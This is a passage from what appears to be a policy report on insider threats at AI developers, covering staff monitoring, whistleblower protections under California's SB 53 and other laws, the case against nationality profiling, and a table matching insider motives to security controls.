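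American law allows a company to disclose messages when it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury. A company should probably call the police only about threats that meet this standard, and its report should normally include the words that worried it. A legal expert quoted by Common Dreams warns that as AI companies become more hated, they will come under pressure to report people who shouldn't be targets.

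### Monitoring and whistleblowers

Monitoring staff can prevent some wrongdoing, but it can also backfire. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee found that theft fell modestly and revenue rose after 392 American restaurants installed software to detect theft. In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues, however, people who believed they were under surveillance were more likely to cheat, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. Treating them fairly reduced the effect. Moore and colleagues warn that excessive monitoring and punishment can alienate staff and make the insider threat worse.

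Developers can reduce this drawback by monitoring important systems instead of people's private lives. An alert when somebody changes a training dataset at 3 a.m. is useful whether the cause is revenge or a mistake. Some of RAND's level 4 measures could require developers to read private messages, track friendships and review social media, which is much more intrusive and may discourage people from speaking up.

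California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing covered employees for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who uses it.

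SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so many engineers are not protected. Nor do they cover someone who goes to a journalist. A broader California law protects all employees who report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or to a supervisor, but a dangerous decision may be legal.

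Federal law also gives people immunity under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law, and it protects people who report securities violations to the SEC. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers more broadly reached Congress in 2025 but does not appear to have become law. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

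A developer can promise more than the law requires. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, offers a choice of recipients, promises to protect them from retaliation and says that non-disparagement agreements won't prevent them from raising safety concerns. These promises deserve some credit, but anonymity is hard to maintain in a system that logs everything. The company has to keep the reporting channel out of the logs that managers and security staff can search, or they will soon be able to identify the employees who use it.

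### Why profiling is a poor control

Judging employees by their nationality is unjust because it makes people answer for what others did. It is also inefficient. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, 500 of them from a country that worries its security team. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the chance of stealing secrets is three in 5,000 for each of those 500 and one in 5,000 for each of their colleagues. The company should then expect 0.3 thieves among the 500 and 0.9 among everyone else. Watching only the 500 would put nearly 500 innocent people under suspicion and still miss three-quarters of the expected thieves.

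When AI developers weigh security measures, they should consider how many researchers might leave because of them, since losing good researchers may help competitors more than a theft would. The US Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022, and ended it after criticism that it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects. In a later survey of about 1,300 such scientists in the United States, by Yu Xie and colleagues, 61% said they had thought about leaving the country.

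Export controls sometimes require a company to restrict certain technology by nationality, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include national clearance at level 5. A developer subject to such a rule should apply it only to the material it covers, explain it openly, and not use it as a reason to suspect someone in other matters.

Opinions about AI's dangers are also a poor warning sign. Many people who work on AI think it could be extremely dangerous, and some joined a developer for that reason. Treating their concern as a security risk would cast suspicion on many of the people most likely to report a real problem, while a careful saboteur would keep quiet.

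### Matching controls to motives

The warning signs below are reasons to look more closely, and none of them is proof of bad intent.

| Motive | Likely target | Warning sign | Useful control | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | A project, shared systems or a manager | A threat, or an unexplained change after a demotion or dismissal | Prompt removal of access, two-person approval, fair appeals | Moderate for access, from past cases; weak for appeals |
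| Conviction, inside the company | A training run or the model weights | Attempts to get around approval or copy weights | Two-person approval, old checkpoints, a trusted way to report dangers | Weak; no known sabotage of this kind at a developer |
| Conviction, outside the company | Executives, other staff and offices | Weapons, travel or searches for a home address | Threat assessment and physical protection | Moderate for assessment; weak for protection |
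| Rivalry or career | Research secrets and designs | Unusual copying before a move to a competitor | Need-to-know access, logs and exit procedures | Moderate, from past thefts |
| Indirect profit from a lie | The share price | Unusual trading before a false story | A fast, accurate denial | Moderate, from a few hoaxes |
| Indirect profit from real harm | Systems, staff or a release date | Unusual bets before an incident | Sabotage controls, physical protection and trading rules | Weak; few proved cases |
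| Direct gain | Weights, customer data or funds | Large or unexplained transfers | Limits on copying and access | Moderate for access limits; little tested on weights |
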